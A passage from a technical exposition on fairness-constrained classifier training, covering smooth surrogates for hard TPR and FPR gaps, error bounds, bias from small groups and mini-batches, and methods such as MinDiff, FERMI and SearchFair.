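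For the surrogate σ(wz), the condition on γ requires every logit to be at least log((1 − γ)/γ)/w away from 0. With γ = 0.01 and w = 1, no predicted probability can lie between 0.01 and 0.99. The forbidden range shrinks to 0.39–0.61 at w = 10 and 0.48–0.52 at w = 50. The drawback of this steepness is the weak gradient described in the previous section.

A calibrated classifier can rarely meet the condition at w = 1. If it gives someone a predicted probability of 0.99, its decision about that person has a 1% chance of being wrong. It could therefore meet the condition for everyone only if its overall error rate were at most γ. An overconfident network may meet it more easily, because its probabilities can be close to 0 or 1 even when its decisions are often wrong.

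### Allowing some people near the threshold

Real datasets usually contain a few people near the threshold. Let q_A and q_B be the shares of the two groups that violate the condition. With σ(wz), a violator's error is at most 0.5 in size, because the surrogate is always on the same side of 0.5 as the decision. Everyone else's error is at most γ. The mean error in group A is therefore at most γ + q_A/2 in size, and the same holds for group B. By the identity,

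|hard gap| ≤ |soft gap| + 2γ + (q_A + q_B)/2.

This bound is exact in the levelling-down example, where everyone in group A ended up far from the threshold and everyone in group B ended up on it. With q_A = 0, q_B = 1 and γ close to 0, the bound is 0.5, which equals the absolute hard gap in that example.

The bound can also be very pessimistic. In the Gaussian example at w = 10, about 22% of group A and 8% of group B are too close to the threshold to meet the condition for γ = 0.01. The bound is about 0.17, but the hard gap is 0.003. Most of the errors above the threshold cancel errors below it, and the bound doesn't account for this because it uses only the sizes of the errors.

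A tighter version averages each person's actual error size instead of dividing people into two classes. For σ(wz), this size is the distance from the surrogate value to the nearer of 0 and 1. If d_A and d_B are the mean distances in the two groups, then

|hard gap − soft gap| ≤ d_A + d_B.

The bound is about 0.045 in the Gaussian example and 0.55 in the running example at w = 1. For a calibrated classifier at w = 1, the mean distance over the whole population equals the error rate. If both groups were typical of the population, a classifier that misclassifies 15% of people would have a bound of roughly 0.3. The plain sigmoid therefore offers little assurance on difficult prediction tasks, even though the actual difference between the soft and hard gaps may be much smaller than the bound.

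The density bound from the previous section replaces these counts with a limit L on the density of scores near the threshold. Suppose the density of predicted probabilities is at most 1, as in a uniform distribution, within 0.3 of the threshold. Keeping the difference between the gaps below 0.02 then requires a temperature of about 0.007 on probabilities, or a steepness of about 36 on logits. The limit has to hold after training, since the fairness penalty can move people's scores towards the threshold.

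A developer can measure the hard gap on the training data directly, so they don't need a bound for it. The bounds are more useful for choosing a steepness and for finding out why a soft gap was misleading. They apply only to the data on which the developer measures the soft gap, so a guarantee for new people also has to allow for sampling error.

### Bounding TPR and FPR separately

Equalised odds requires one bound for people with label 1 and another for people with label 0. Each bound uses the soft gap, γ and shares of violators for its own label. A small soft TPR gap doesn't bound the FPR gap, and the classifier may be far more confident about one label than the other.

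The shares also have to be calculated within each cell. Suppose 20 people in a dataset of 10,000 are near the threshold. They make up 0.2% of the data, but if all 20 are unqualified members of group B and that cell contains 100 people, q_B is 0.2 and the FPR bound rises by 0.10.

### Errors in two published bounds

Two papers state tighter bounds than the ones above. For a soft gap of at most ε, with everyone's surrogate value within γ of their decision, Yao and colleagues give a limit of ½ε + γ. Khatti and colleagues adapt the theorem and give ε + γ. Both concern demographic parity, but the reasoning would be the same for TPR or FPR. Neither bound is correct as printed, as three examples show:

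| Example | γ | Soft gap | Hard gap | ½ε + γ | ε + γ | (ε + γ)/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person per group, with values 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Nine people per group, as above | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Completely confident scores | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Yao and colleagues' proof wrongly assumes that the surrogate passes through the origin. It replaces φ(z) with −φ(|z|) for rejected people, which is valid for a function that runs from −1 to 1 and equals 0 at the threshold. But the sigmoid equals 0.5 at the threshold, and σ(−z) is 1 − σ(z), not −σ(z). The rescaled function 2σ(wz) − 1 has the required symmetry, but its soft gap and its distance from the decision are both twice those of σ(wz). Including both factors of 2 changes the limit to ε + 2γ.

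Khatti and colleagues make this rescaling explicitly and correctly double ε. But they still place the rescaled surrogate between 1 − γ and 1 for accepted people, when doubling the scale widens that range to between 1 − 2γ and 1. Correcting this error also gives the bound ε + 2γ. The bound (ε + γ)/(1 − γ) is at least as tight whenever ε + 2γ is below 1.

With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the correct value is 0.061. Khatti and colleagues' formula gives 0.060, so its error hardly matters with a steep surrogate. Yao and colleagues' formula gives 0.035, which could lead a developer to accept a soft gap almost twice as large as it should be.

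Yao and colleagues also have a version that allows k exceptions. It adds ½(1/N_A + 1/N_B)k, where N_A and N_B are the group sizes. This counts every exception as if it belonged to both groups. In Bank Marketing, where one group is about 20 times the size of the other, exceptions amounting to 1% of the larger group would add about 0.10. Counting them only in the larger group would add 0.005.

This affects their argument that balanced datasets give tighter guarantees. When each exception counts only in its own group, the bound depends on the share of exceptions in each group, not on the groups' relative sizes. Their other argument uses a coefficient that grows as the groups become less balanced, but that coefficient belongs to the covariance version of the theorem and comes from the group-size constant described earlier. Balanced data may still help for statistical reasons, but these bounds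 don't show that it does.

### Disparate-impact constraints on Adult and Law

Khatti and colleagues tested whether limiting a surrogate for the fairness gap also limits the gap in actual decisions. They point out that Yao and colleagues trained with a penalty, which does not ensure that the soft gap stays below a chosen ε. Khatti and colleagues instead impose the limit as a constraint, using an optimiser that solves a small quadratic problem at each step.

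The disparate impact constraint required the lower of two groups' soft acceptance rates to be at least δ times the higher one, so δ = 0.8 corresponds to the 80% rule. After training, the researchers calculated the largest δ that the actual decisions satisfied.

For the Adult dataset, they trained a neural network with two hidden layers on 26,048 people grouped by gender. For the Law dataset, which comes from a study of bar passage among law students, they trained a linear model on 16,638 people grouped by race. They compared the sigmoid with a "smoothed step", a rounded version of a ramp that rises from 0 to 1.

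Without scaling, the actual value of δ was far from the requested value with the sigmoid but close to it with the smoothed step. When the inputs of both functions were multiplied by 50, the two values agreed closely on both datasets.

The unscaled sigmoid performs poorly because these models already output a probability p, and the surrogate applies a second sigmoid to p minus the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the surrogate can only range from about 0.38 to 0.62. The ratio of any two soft rates is then at least 0.61, so a constraint with δ = 0.6 has no effect on any classifier. In the Adult training data, about 31% of men and 11% of women have label 1. A perfect and completely confident classifier would have an acceptance ratio of 0.36, but its surrogate ratio would be 0.89, which satisfies the 80% rule.

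The unscaled smoothed step is close to p itself over the same range, so its good result is evidence that ordinary soft rates worked reasonably well on these two tasks. It does not show that a ramp is better than a sigmoid applied once to the logit. With the scaling of 50, the sigmoid of p is within 0.01 of the decision for everyone whose probability is more than about 0.09 from the threshold. The margin bound would therefore predict the close agreement if few people were nearer than that.

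The agreement did not hold for every constraint. When Khatti and colleagues limited a different measure, which they call equal impact, at δ = 0.8 on Law, the surrogate was exactly at the limit but the actual decisions were inside it by 0.17. The constraint was therefore stricter than intended, which can reduce accuracy but does not cause unfairness by that measure.

Accuracy on Law is also a weak test of whether the models remained useful. With the disparate-impact constraint at δ = 0.8, accuracy was 90.1%, but predicting label 1 for everyone would have achieved 89.1% and satisfied the constraint perfectly. On Adult, the constrained model was clearly more accurate than a constant prediction, at 81.4% against 75.6%.

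The main results are for training data, although an appendix reports similar accuracy and fairness on test data. The experiments did not test equalised odds. The error from substituting soft rates for hard ones also affects a ratio constraint on acceptance rates differently from a limit on a gap. Under the margin condition, a soft ratio of at least δ guarantees only that the lower hard rate is at least δ times the higher one, minus γ/(1 − γ). If the higher rate is 20%, δ is 0.8 and γ is 0.01, the actual ratio could be as low as 0.75.

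### Training towards the right decisions

A surrogate can lead to good decisions even if its soft gap is a poor measure of the hard gap. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) study Fisher consistency in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*. A surrogate objective is Fisher consistent if the classifier that minimises it makes the same decisions as the one that minimises the original objective. The comparison assumes data on the whole population and a classifier flexible enough to represent any function.

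In their setting, the original objective is a weighted error rate plus a multiple of the signed hard gap. They prove necessary and sufficient conditions for consistency under demographic parity and equality of opportunity, but not under equalised odds. The conditions require the slopes of the prediction loss and the fairness surrogate at the threshold to match in a particular way. The proof also requires convex surrogates, which excludes the sigmoid.

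Cross-entropy combined with the linear surrogate meets the conditions for demographic parity, despite the linear gap's failures described earlier. For people with features x, let η be the probability of label 1, and let c measure how much accepting them increases the gap. The part of the surrogate objective that concerns these people is their expected cross-entropy plus λcz. Setting its slope to zero gives

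σ(z) = η − λc.

The decision is positive when η − λc is above 0.5. This is also the best rule when the objective is half the error rate plus λ times the signed hard gap, with the gap scaled in the same way. The result requires η − λc to be between 0 and 1 for everyone, because otherwise the loss has no lower bound. In a simulation with 20,000 people, this condition held for λ up to about 1.18. The trained classifier stayed close to the optimum below that value and quickly got worse above it.

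Song and colleagues also show how far the decisions can be from optimal when training stops early. For cross-entropy with the linear surrogate, if the surrogate objective is within u of its minimum, the original objective is within √(u/2) of its own, which is 0.1 when u = 0.02. The bound applies to the combined objective, not the hard gap itself, so a classifier can meet it and still have a sizeable hard gap if its error rate is low or λ is small.

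Their application to 150,000 consumer credit records shows why the hard gap still needs monitoring. They trained a classifier with a hinge loss to predict serious delinquency and compared TPRs for borrowers under 25 and older borrowers. The absolute gap was 0.127 without a fairness term. As λ increased, the gap fell and then rose, as expected with a signed penalty, which keeps shifting the TPRs in the same direction after they become equal.

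A similar calculation works for the plain sigmoid and extends to equalised odds. Replacing λcz with λcσ(z), and writing p for σ(z), changes the condition for a minimum to

p − η + λc × p(1 − p) = 0.

If λc is between −1 and 1, the left side rises with p, so there is exactly one solution. That solution is above 0.5 when η − λc/4 is above 0.5. The classifier therefore makes the same decisions as one that minimises half the error rate plus λ/4 times the signed hard gap. The factor of 1/4 comes from the sigmoid's slope at the threshold.

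For equalised odds, c combines the effects of accepting these people on the TPR and FPR gaps. The condition on λc holds whenever λ is smaller than the share of the population in the smallest of the four cells. An absolute penalty leads to the same decisions as long as neither soft gap has reached 0, and the group that each soft gap favours determines the sign of its term.

Under these assumptions, varying λ produces classifiers with the best possible trade-offs between accuracy and the signed hard gaps, even though each classifier's soft gap may be far from its hard gap. A developer who uses the soft gap to decide which λ is large enough can therefore choose the wrong value, and using the hard gap instead avoids that mistake. The result does not cover larger multipliers, models with limited flexibility or small training sets, so the trade-off may be worse in those cases.

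## Bias and variance in small groups and mini-batches

The bounds in the previous section compare soft and hard gaps for the same people. A lender also needs to know how the classifier will treat future applicants, and a small group gives a poor estimate of that. Suppose the training data contain 2,000 qualified people in group A and 20 in group B. In the wider population, both groups have a hard TPR of 0.7, and predicted probabilities among their qualified members have a standard deviation of about 0.3. Normally distributed logits with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2.3 would produce roughly these figures and a soft TPR of 0.66.

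### Sampling error in a group of 20

The standard error of a rate is the typical distance between its value in a random sample and its population value. For a hard TPR of h measured on n people, it is √(h(1 − h)/n). For a soft TPR, it is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities.

| Standard error | Hard TPR | Soft TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, 2,000 people | 0.010 | 0.007 |
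| Group B, 20 people | 0.102 | 0.067 |
| Gap between the groups | 0.103 | 0.067 |

Almost all the error in the gap comes from group B. Doubling group A to 4,000 people would leave the last row unchanged to three decimal places.

The soft rate varies less than the hard rate because each decision counts as 0 or 1, while most predicted probabilities lie in between. But the soft rate can be biased. Here it is centred on 0.66 instead of the population's hard TPR of 0.70, because of the smoothing bias described earlier. For group B, the bias and sampling error together give a typical error of about 0.08, so the soft rate is still a better estimate of the population's hard TPR than the hard rate measured on 20 people. For group A, the soft rate's typical error is about 0.04, while the hard rate's is only 0.01.

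Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit on the error that doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. Replacing one person in group A changes the gap by at most 1/n_A, and replacing one in group B changes it by at most 1/n_B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured gap is therefore within

√(½ × ln(2/δ) × (1/n_A + 1/n_B))

of the population gap. For δ = 0.05 the limit is about 0.31, for hard and soft gaps alike. It is a cautious limit, since a normal approximation gives about 0.20 for the hard gap and 0.13 for the soft one. All three figures assume that the developer chose the classifier without using these 2,020 people. Training on them can make the error larger.

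An appendix by Yao and colleagues contains a version of this bound for demographic parity that has 1/N in place of 1/n_A + 1/n_B, where N is the total sample size. Applied to TPR in this example, that formula would give a limit of about 0.03, but the measured hard gap would differ from the population gap by more than that in about 80% of samples. The formula's limit is far too low whenever one group is small.

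Another theorem in the same appendix uses the group sizes correctly. It limits the variance of the hard gap to ¼(1/n_A + 1/n_B), so the standard deviation here is at most 0.112. If the 2,020 people were divided equally between the groups, the limit on the standard deviation would be 0.022. This is a good statistical argument for balancing the data, but only by recruiting more members of group B. Discarding all but 20 members of group A would raise the limit to 0.158, and copying existing members of group B would not reduce the variance, because it adds no new people.

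Yao and colleagues nevertheless found that both kinds of resampling made classifiers fairer but sometimes less accurate. Neither kind adds new information about the smaller group, so the improvement in fairness may come from giving that group more weight in the prediction loss.

### Why penalties overstate a gap

Sampling errors in a signed gap average out to zero, but a penalty squares the gap or takes its absolute value, so errors in both directions increase it. Let Δ be the population gap and Δ̂ the measured one. Because the average of a squared quantity is its squared mean plus its variance,

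E[Δ̂²] = Δ² + Var(Δ̂).

The absolute value has a similar upward bias. If Δ̂ is normally distributed and there is no true gap, the average of |Δ̂| is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard error of Δ̂. The table applies both results to the soft gap in the example.

| True soft gap | Average measured absolute gap | Average measured squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.0045 |
| 0.05 | 0.068 | 0.0070 |
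| 0.10 | 0.104 | 0.0145 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.0445 |

The sample estimate badly overstates the absolute gap only when the true gap is smaller than about one standard error, but developers would like a fairness penalty to bring the gap into that range. With a tolerance of 0.02, a classifier with no true soft gap would fail the test in about 77% of samples.

Training then corrects for a disparity that does not exist. Suppose group B's soft TPR is, by chance, 0.054 below its true value in the training sample. If training raises the scores of qualified members of group B by 0.054 on average, and the scores of future qualified members rise equally, the classifier will have a true gap of 0.054 in group B's favour.

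### Correcting a measured disparity

The same bias affects fairness audits. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six ways of summarising differences between many groups, including the largest rate minus the smallest, the average distance from the mean and the variance. In simulations with 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups, all six overstated the true differences. The bias grew with the number of groups, because dividing the same number of people into more groups made each group smaller.

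Suppose 100 groups of 50 people all have a true rate of 0.8. Each measured rate has a standard error of 0.057, so the highest and lowest measured rates would typically differ by almost 0.3. An auditor comparing age groups with language groups could find a larger disparity by language merely because there are more languages.

For the variance, the bias has an exact formula. If Y_k is the measured rate in group k, μ_k its true value and σ_k its standard error, then with K groups

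E[variance of the Y_k] = variance of the μ_k + (1/K) × Σ σ_k².

With two groups, the variance is half the squared gap, and this reduces to the formula for E[Δ̂²] above. The correction subtracts an estimate of the average σ_k² and replaces a negative result with 0. William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954.

Suppose an auditor finds a hard TPR of 0.8 in group A and 0.7 in group B, where 14 out of 20 were accepted. The squared gap is 0.010, but the estimated variance of the gap is 0.011, so the corrected value is 0. This gap of 10 percentage points is no larger than chance alone would typically produce.

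(The estimate of σ_k² should be unbiased too. For a hard rate, Lum and colleagues use Y_k(1 − Y_k)/n_k, which is on average 5% too low when n_k is 20. Dividing by n_k − 1 removes this error. Replacing negative results with 0 also introduces a small upward bias.)

The usual way to attach an uncertainty interval to such a summary is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data with replacement and recalculates the summary each time. This adds a second layer of sampling error. The original rate already differs from the true one, and each bootstrap rate differs from the original. The variance of a bootstrap rate is

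2μ_k(1 − μ_k)/n_k − μ_k(1 − μ_k)/n_k²,

which is almost twice the original sampling variance. Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" estimator subtracts an estimate of this larger amount from each bootstrap result. They tested it with 5,000 people in 100 groups. An accurate 95% interval should contain the true variance in about 95% of simulations.

| Groups | True rates | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
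|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people each | all 0.8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| 10 to 90 people | all 0.8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| 50 people each | 0.1 to 0.9 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| 10 to 90 people | 0.1 to 0.9 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were truly equal, the uncorrected intervals never contained the correct answer.

They also trained a gradient-boosting classifier on the Adult data and compared its TPR across five racial groups and eight age groups. The oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. The uncorrected intervals indicated a clear disparity by race and by age, but both double-corrected intervals included zero. Some groups were too small to distinguish a moderate disparity from none, so this result does not show that the classifier treated the groups equally.

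### Few or no group members in a mini-batch

Mini-batches add a second source of error, because each training step measures the gap on only part of the training data. The mini-batch gap estimates the gap in the full training set rather than the gap in the population.

Suppose 1% of the examples are qualified members of group B and the rest are qualified members of group A. This is almost exactly the split in the example. A random batch of 256 then contains 2.6 members of group B on average, and 7.6% of batches contain none. Adding unqualified people to the data would further reduce the share of qualified group B members.

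In a batch without group B, the soft TPR of group B is 0 divided by 0. Many programs avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator. Mondal and colleagues recommend such a constant to keep TPR gradients from exploding when a subgroup has few positive examples. But the constant also makes the soft TPR of an absent group 0, so the batch seems to have a gap of 0.66, and the penalty lowers the scores of everyone in group A. It is safer to skip the penalty for that batch.

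Batches with only a few members of group B cause a subtler problem. Let g be the soft gap in the full training set and ĝ the soft gap in a batch with n_A and n_B qualified members of the two groups. If v_A and v_B are the variances of the predicted probabilities in the two cells, the average squared gap over such batches is

E[ĝ²] = g² + v_A/n_A + v_B/n_B.

Because of the last two terms, a squared batch penalty also penalises the variance of scores within each group, weighted by one over the number of group members in the batch. This weight is about 0.004 for group A and averages 0.49 for group B over the batches that contain at least one member of B. With a variance of 0.09, group B's term is about 0.044, as large as the penalty for a true soft gap of 0.21.

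A batch with a single member of group B shows how this works. Suppose both groups have a soft TPR of 0.66, so there is no gap to close. If the one member has a score of 0.26, the batch gap is 0.40 and the penalty raises that score. If the next batch contains only someone with a score of 0.91, the gap is −0.25 and the penalty lowers it. More generally, someone in group B with a score of p_i contributes an extra term to the average slope of the penalty,

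2 × (p_i − mean score in B)/n_B²,

so gradient descent moves every score in the group towards the group's mean.

This compression can create a hard gap. If all qualified members of group B scored 0.66, the classifier would accept all of them, while the hard TPR in group A would remain about 0.7. The soft gap would be 0 and the hard gap −0.3. A large λ can outweigh cross-entropy's resistance to this compression. An absolute penalty also tends to compress scores, since a wider spread increases the average absolute batch gap.

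### Unbiased estimates from a batch

The signed gap is easier to estimate than its square. Across batches that contain someone from each group, ĝ averages to g, because those people are a random sample of their cells. Squaring ĝ or taking its absolute value introduces the bias.

Bendekgey and Sudderth avoid both operations by writing their signed penalty as a sum over individual people. For TPR, a qualified member of group A contributes φ(z_i)/p_A1, a qualified member of group B contributes −φ(z_i)/p_B1, and everyone else contributes 0, where p_A1 and p_B1 are the fractions of the entire dataset that are qualified members of A and B. The average contribution in a random batch is an unbiased estimate of the soft gap, even if some batches contain nobody from group B.

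Bendekgey and Sudderth trained their image networks this way on batches of 32. A cell with 1% of the data would be empty in about 72% of such batches, so a method that needed every group in every batch would be hard to use for small groups. But dividing by whole-dataset counts makes the estimate noisier. In the example with batches of 256, the estimated gap has a standard deviation of about 0.46, compared with 0.21 when the program divides by the counts in the batch and skips empty ones. Most of the extra noise arises because the number of group B members varies between batches. If a developer squared this estimate, the bias would be about 0.21 instead of 0.044, so whole-dataset counts help only if the penalty is linear.

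Khatti and colleagues instead draw a fixed number of people from each group for every batch, and prove that this makes the batch gap an unbiased estimate of the true gap. It also prevents empty groups and reduces noise. For equalised odds, the developer has to fix the number for each combination of group and label, because a batch with 32 members of group B may still contain no qualified ones.

The theorem covers Khatti and colleagues' disparate-impact constraints, which are linear in the two rates, but not the squared gap they use as a regulariser. Khatti and colleagues report that mini-batch training on Adult and Law could satisfy fairness constraints without compromising accuracy. The smallest group in either training set had 2,643 people, so these runs did not test a group as small as 20.

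A developer who wants a squared penalty can use two independent batches. If ĝ₁ and ĝ₂ are their soft gaps, then

E[ĝ₁ × ĝ₂] = g × g = g²,

because the errors in the two batches are unrelated. The corresponding gradient is 2ĝ₁ times the gradient of ĝ₂. One batch determines how strongly to push and in which direction, and the other determines whose scores to move. A person's own score no longer affects the strength of the push on it, so the compression disappears on average.

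A single batch can give the same result if the program subtracts the gap's estimated variance from the squared gap, as in Cochran's correction. This requires at least two people from each group, and 27% of the random batches in the example have fewer than two from group B. Replacing negative results with 0 during training would bring back some of the bias.

The table gives the average estimate of the squared soft gap when the true value is 0. It excludes batches in which an estimate is undefined.

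| Method | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Random batch of 256, divided by counts in the batch | 0.044 |
| Random batch of 256, divided by whole-dataset counts | 0.21 |
| 32 qualified people from each group | 0.006 |
| Product of gaps from two independent batches | 0 |
| Squared gap minus its estimated variance | 0 |

Drawing 32 people from a group of 20 requires repeating some of them. This is harmless for estimating the gap in the training data, but it doesn't reduce the sampling error that comes from having only 20 people from the population.

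### MinDiff and separate data streams

Drawing equal numbers from both groups for the whole training step would give the smaller group too much weight in the prediction loss. MinDiff, a fairness method from Google, avoids this by using separate batches for the prediction loss and the fairness term. According to TensorFlow's *MinDiff Requirements*, the method needs three datasets: the original training set, examples from the sensitive group and examples from outside it. To reduce an FPR gap, the sensitive-group dataset should contain only people with label 0. In TensorFlow's *min diff data preparation*, each step combines an ordinary batch of 128 with 32 women and 32 men for the fairness term. The sample code discards incomplete batches, so a group of 20 would supply no batches unless the developer first repeated its members.

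MinDiff's fairness term usually compares whole score distributions instead of means. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is based on a measure of how similar two scores are:

k(p, q) = exp(−(p − q)²/l²).

The similarity is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length l, set to 0.1, determines how quickly it falls. The MMD is the average similarity within group A, plus the average similarity within group B, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. With unlimited data, it is 0 only if the two groups' score distributions are the same. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) describes the MMD, when applied to people with label 1, as a differentiable proxy for the gap in false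 negative rates.

Prost and colleagues compared the MMD with an earlier penalty on the correlation between scores and group membership among people with label 0. With two groups, this correlation is the soft FPR gap multiplied by √(q(1 − q)) and divided by the standard deviation of these people's scores, where q is one group's share of them. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing distribution matching with an ordinary soft penalty.

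In experiments averaged over 20 runs, a small neural network trained on Adult with batches of 256 and no fairness term had an accuracy of 84.5% and a hard FPR gap of 0.12 between men and women. The correlation penalty did not reduce the gap below 0.02, and at high weights accuracy fell to about 65%, worse than predicting a low income for everyone. The MMD penalty reduced the gap to below 0.01 while keeping accuracy above 83%. In an industrial classifier, the ratio of the protected group's FPR to the majority's was 5.22 with the correlation penalty and 2.82 with the MMD penalty.

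Zero correlation guarantees only that the groups have equal mean scores. This strengthens the explanation from Prost and colleagues, who suggest that the correlation penalty matches only the mean and variance of the scores. However, the groups in the Adult experiment were large, so the results provide little evidence about small groups.

For small groups, the formula they give has the same bias as the squared gap. Its within-group averages include each person's similarity to themselves, which is always 1. If the two groups have the same distribution, the average MMD in a batch is

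(1/n_A + 1/n_B) × (1 − average similarity of two different people).

With 32 people from each group and roughly normal scores with a standard deviation of 0.3, the bias term is about 0.05. A true difference of 0.1 between the groups' mean scores would add only about 0.009 to the estimate. Training can reduce the bias term by compressing the scores within each group. Leaving out each person's comparison with themselves and dividing by the number of remaining pairs makes the estimate unbiased.

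*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) extends MinDiff to equalised odds by matching the distributions separately for each true label. With more than two groups, it matches each group to the overall distribution, or to a weighted mixture if the groups overlap.

### FERMI and the squared gap as a maximum

Another way to remove the batch bias is to rewrite the square so that the gap appears only linearly. For any number g,

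g² = max over u of (2ug − u²),

and the maximum is at u = g. For a fixed u, the expression in brackets is linear in g, so a batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. Training then alternates between two updates. It changes the model's parameters to lower 2uĝ along with the prediction loss, and it moves u towards the latest batch gap. The variable u acts as a running average of the gap over many batches, so the strength of the penalty no longer depends on the two or three members of group B in the current one.

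Lowy and colleagues apply this idea in FERMI, the method of *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021). It penalises a measure of dependence called exponential Rényi mutual information, or ERMI. When decisions are random draws from the predicted probabilities, there are two groups and everyone has the same true label, ERMI reduces to

q(1 − q) × (soft gap)² / (r(1 − r)),

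where q is group A's share and r is the overall soft rate. FERMI is therefore closely related to an ordinary squared penalty. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 for equal groups but only 0.0098 for groups of 2,000 and 20. To penalise the same gap equally strongly, a developer would need a λ about 25 times as large.

*Dr. FERMI* (2023), a version designed for data that change after training, correctly warns that simply calculating the penalty on mini-batches may produce unfair models, but it overstates the problem when it says that this approach fails to converge. The gradient of a batch penalty is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average batch penalty, so training can still converge, but to a minimum of the wrong objective, one that includes the spread of scores within each group. *f-FERM* (2023) extends the unbiased method to f-divergences, a broad family of measures of the difference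 between two distributions.

These methods give unbiased estimates for the training data but not for the population. *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* (2022) notes that ERMI measured on a sample is an asymptotically unbiased estimate of its population value, so the bias disappears as the sample grows. With 20 people in group B, the squared soft gap in the formula is still too large on average.

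### Steep sigmoids and noisy gradients

Making the sigmoid steeper brings the soft rate closer to the hard rate, and its standard error in group B rises from 0.067 towards 0.102. The effect on the gradient is much greater. If every logit in a group shifts by the same small amount, the soft TPR changes at a rate of

(1/n) × Σ wσ(wz_i)(1 − σ(wz_i)).

This is the kernel estimate described earlier of f(0), the group's density at the threshold. For a small temperature T = 1/w, the terms in the sum have a mean of about f(0). The mean of their squares is about f(0)/(6T), because the area under (σ(u)(1 − σ(u)))² is 1/6. The variance of the estimate is therefore approximately

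(f(0)/(6T) − f(0)²)/n.

In the example f(0) is about 0.15. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimate as a percentage of that value.

| Steepness w | Temperature T | 20 people | 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 71% | 7% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 165% | 17% |

The approximation fails at w = 1, but a separate calculation for normally distributed logits gives a relative error of roughly 15% for 20 people.

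These errors arise because so few people are near the threshold. At w = 50, 90% of the area under the sigmoid's slope lies within 0.06 of the threshold. In 70% of samples of 20, nobody has a logit in that range. Group B then contributes almost no gradient, and training can change the soft gap only through group A. If group A has the higher TPR, training narrows the gap by lowering that TPR, which is known as levelling down. In the other 30% of samples, the gradient for group B depends mainly on one or two people.

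Larger batches and more training steps reduce the noise from batch sampling, but they can't correct for an unusual set of 20 people. A smaller steepness w can, but it adds smoothing bias. In kernel estimation, the temperature that gives the most accurate density estimate from n people is proportional to n^(−1/5). For the normal distribution in the example, this temperature is about 0.8 for 20 people (w of about 1.3) and about 0.3 for 2,000 (w of about 3.2).

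A different steepness for each group would create a soft gap even between groups with identical scores, because their smoothing biases would differ. With one steepness for both groups, a developer must choose between a noisy gradient for group B and a larger smoothing bias for both groups. The calculation covers only a common shift of the logits. A neural network can move some people's scores more than others', so the best steepness in practice may be different.

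### Many intersecting groups

Combining several characteristics, such as race, sex and age, can produce very small groups. Lum and colleagues found that some combinations of race and gender in the Adult dataset have fewer than 50 people, and that many combinations of race and ten-year age band have only one person. Equalised odds divides each group further by true label.

How a penalty combines groups affects how noisy it is. Mondal and colleagues average the absolute gaps over all pairs of groups. With ten groups, each appears in 9 of the 45 pairs, so a group of 20 people affects 20% of the terms. If the penalty compared each group with the overall rate, as *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* does with distributions, the group would directly affect only one term in ten. Comparing two small groups is also noisier than comparing a small group with a large one. If both groups have 20 qualified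 people and there is no true gap, the average absolute soft gap is 0.076, compared with 0.054 when one group is large.

The 228 groups in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* contain, on average, about five people with label 1. A hard TPR of 0.7 measured on five people has a standard error of 0.20. The paper's method shrinks the gradient for small gaps, which protects training from reacting to such random differences.

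This protection can also hide real gaps in the smallest groups. With 20 qualified people in group B, a hard gap must exceed about 0.20 to be clearly distinguishable from chance. A penalty that ignores smaller gaps would allow a classifier to reject an extra 15% of group B's qualified applicants, although the same shortfall would be unmistakable in a group of 2,000. Only more data from the small group, or an assumption that it resembles a larger one, can remove this trade-off.

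## Correcting the surrogate with measured error rates during training

Training can use the value of a hard gap even though the gap has no useful slope. In several methods, the surrogate's slope gives the direction in which to move each parameter, and the hard gap sets the strength of the fairness term.

### Training with a list of multipliers

The simplest method leaves the training algorithm unchanged. A developer trains a classifier with an ordinary soft penalty for each of several values of λ, then measures each classifier's accuracy and hard gaps on held-out validation data. The developer keeps the most accurate classifier whose hard TPR and FPR gaps are both within ε. The soft gap affects which classifiers training produces, but not which one the developer chooses.

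Tuning λ takes many training runs. Yao and colleagues tried 50 values, from 0.1 to 5. A developer who wanted separate multipliers for TPR and FPR would need 2,500 runs to try every pair of these values.

The search can also cover other settings. Lohaus and colleagues tested a procedure that discards settings with less than 90% of the best accuracy, then picks the fairest of the rest. This tended to make the competing methods fairer. But regularisation strength was one of the settings, so it was no longer clear whether the fairness constraint or a simpler model caused the improvement.

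Choosing the classifier with the smallest of many measured gaps also tends to select one whose gap was underestimated by chance. Suppose 20 classifiers each have a true gap of 0.10, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.103, as in the earlier example with 20 qualified people in group B. If the errors were independent, the smallest measured absolute gap would average about 0.01. Errors measured on the same validation data are correlated, which weakens the effect, but the developer still needs separate test data for an unbiased estimate.

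### SearchFair's binary search

SearchFair, the method of Lohaus and colleagues, needs far fewer runs. It penalises a signed gap, so increasing λ first shrinks the favoured group's advantage and then reverses it. For equality of opportunity, the algorithm has four steps.

1. Train with λ = 0 and measure the hard TPR gap. If it favours group A, use the hinge upper bound on TPR_A − TPR_B as the penalty. If it favours group B, use the bound for the opposite direction.
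2. Train with λ = 1. If the hard gap now has the opposite sign, some value of λ in between should bring it to 0. If not, try a different upper limit or penalty.
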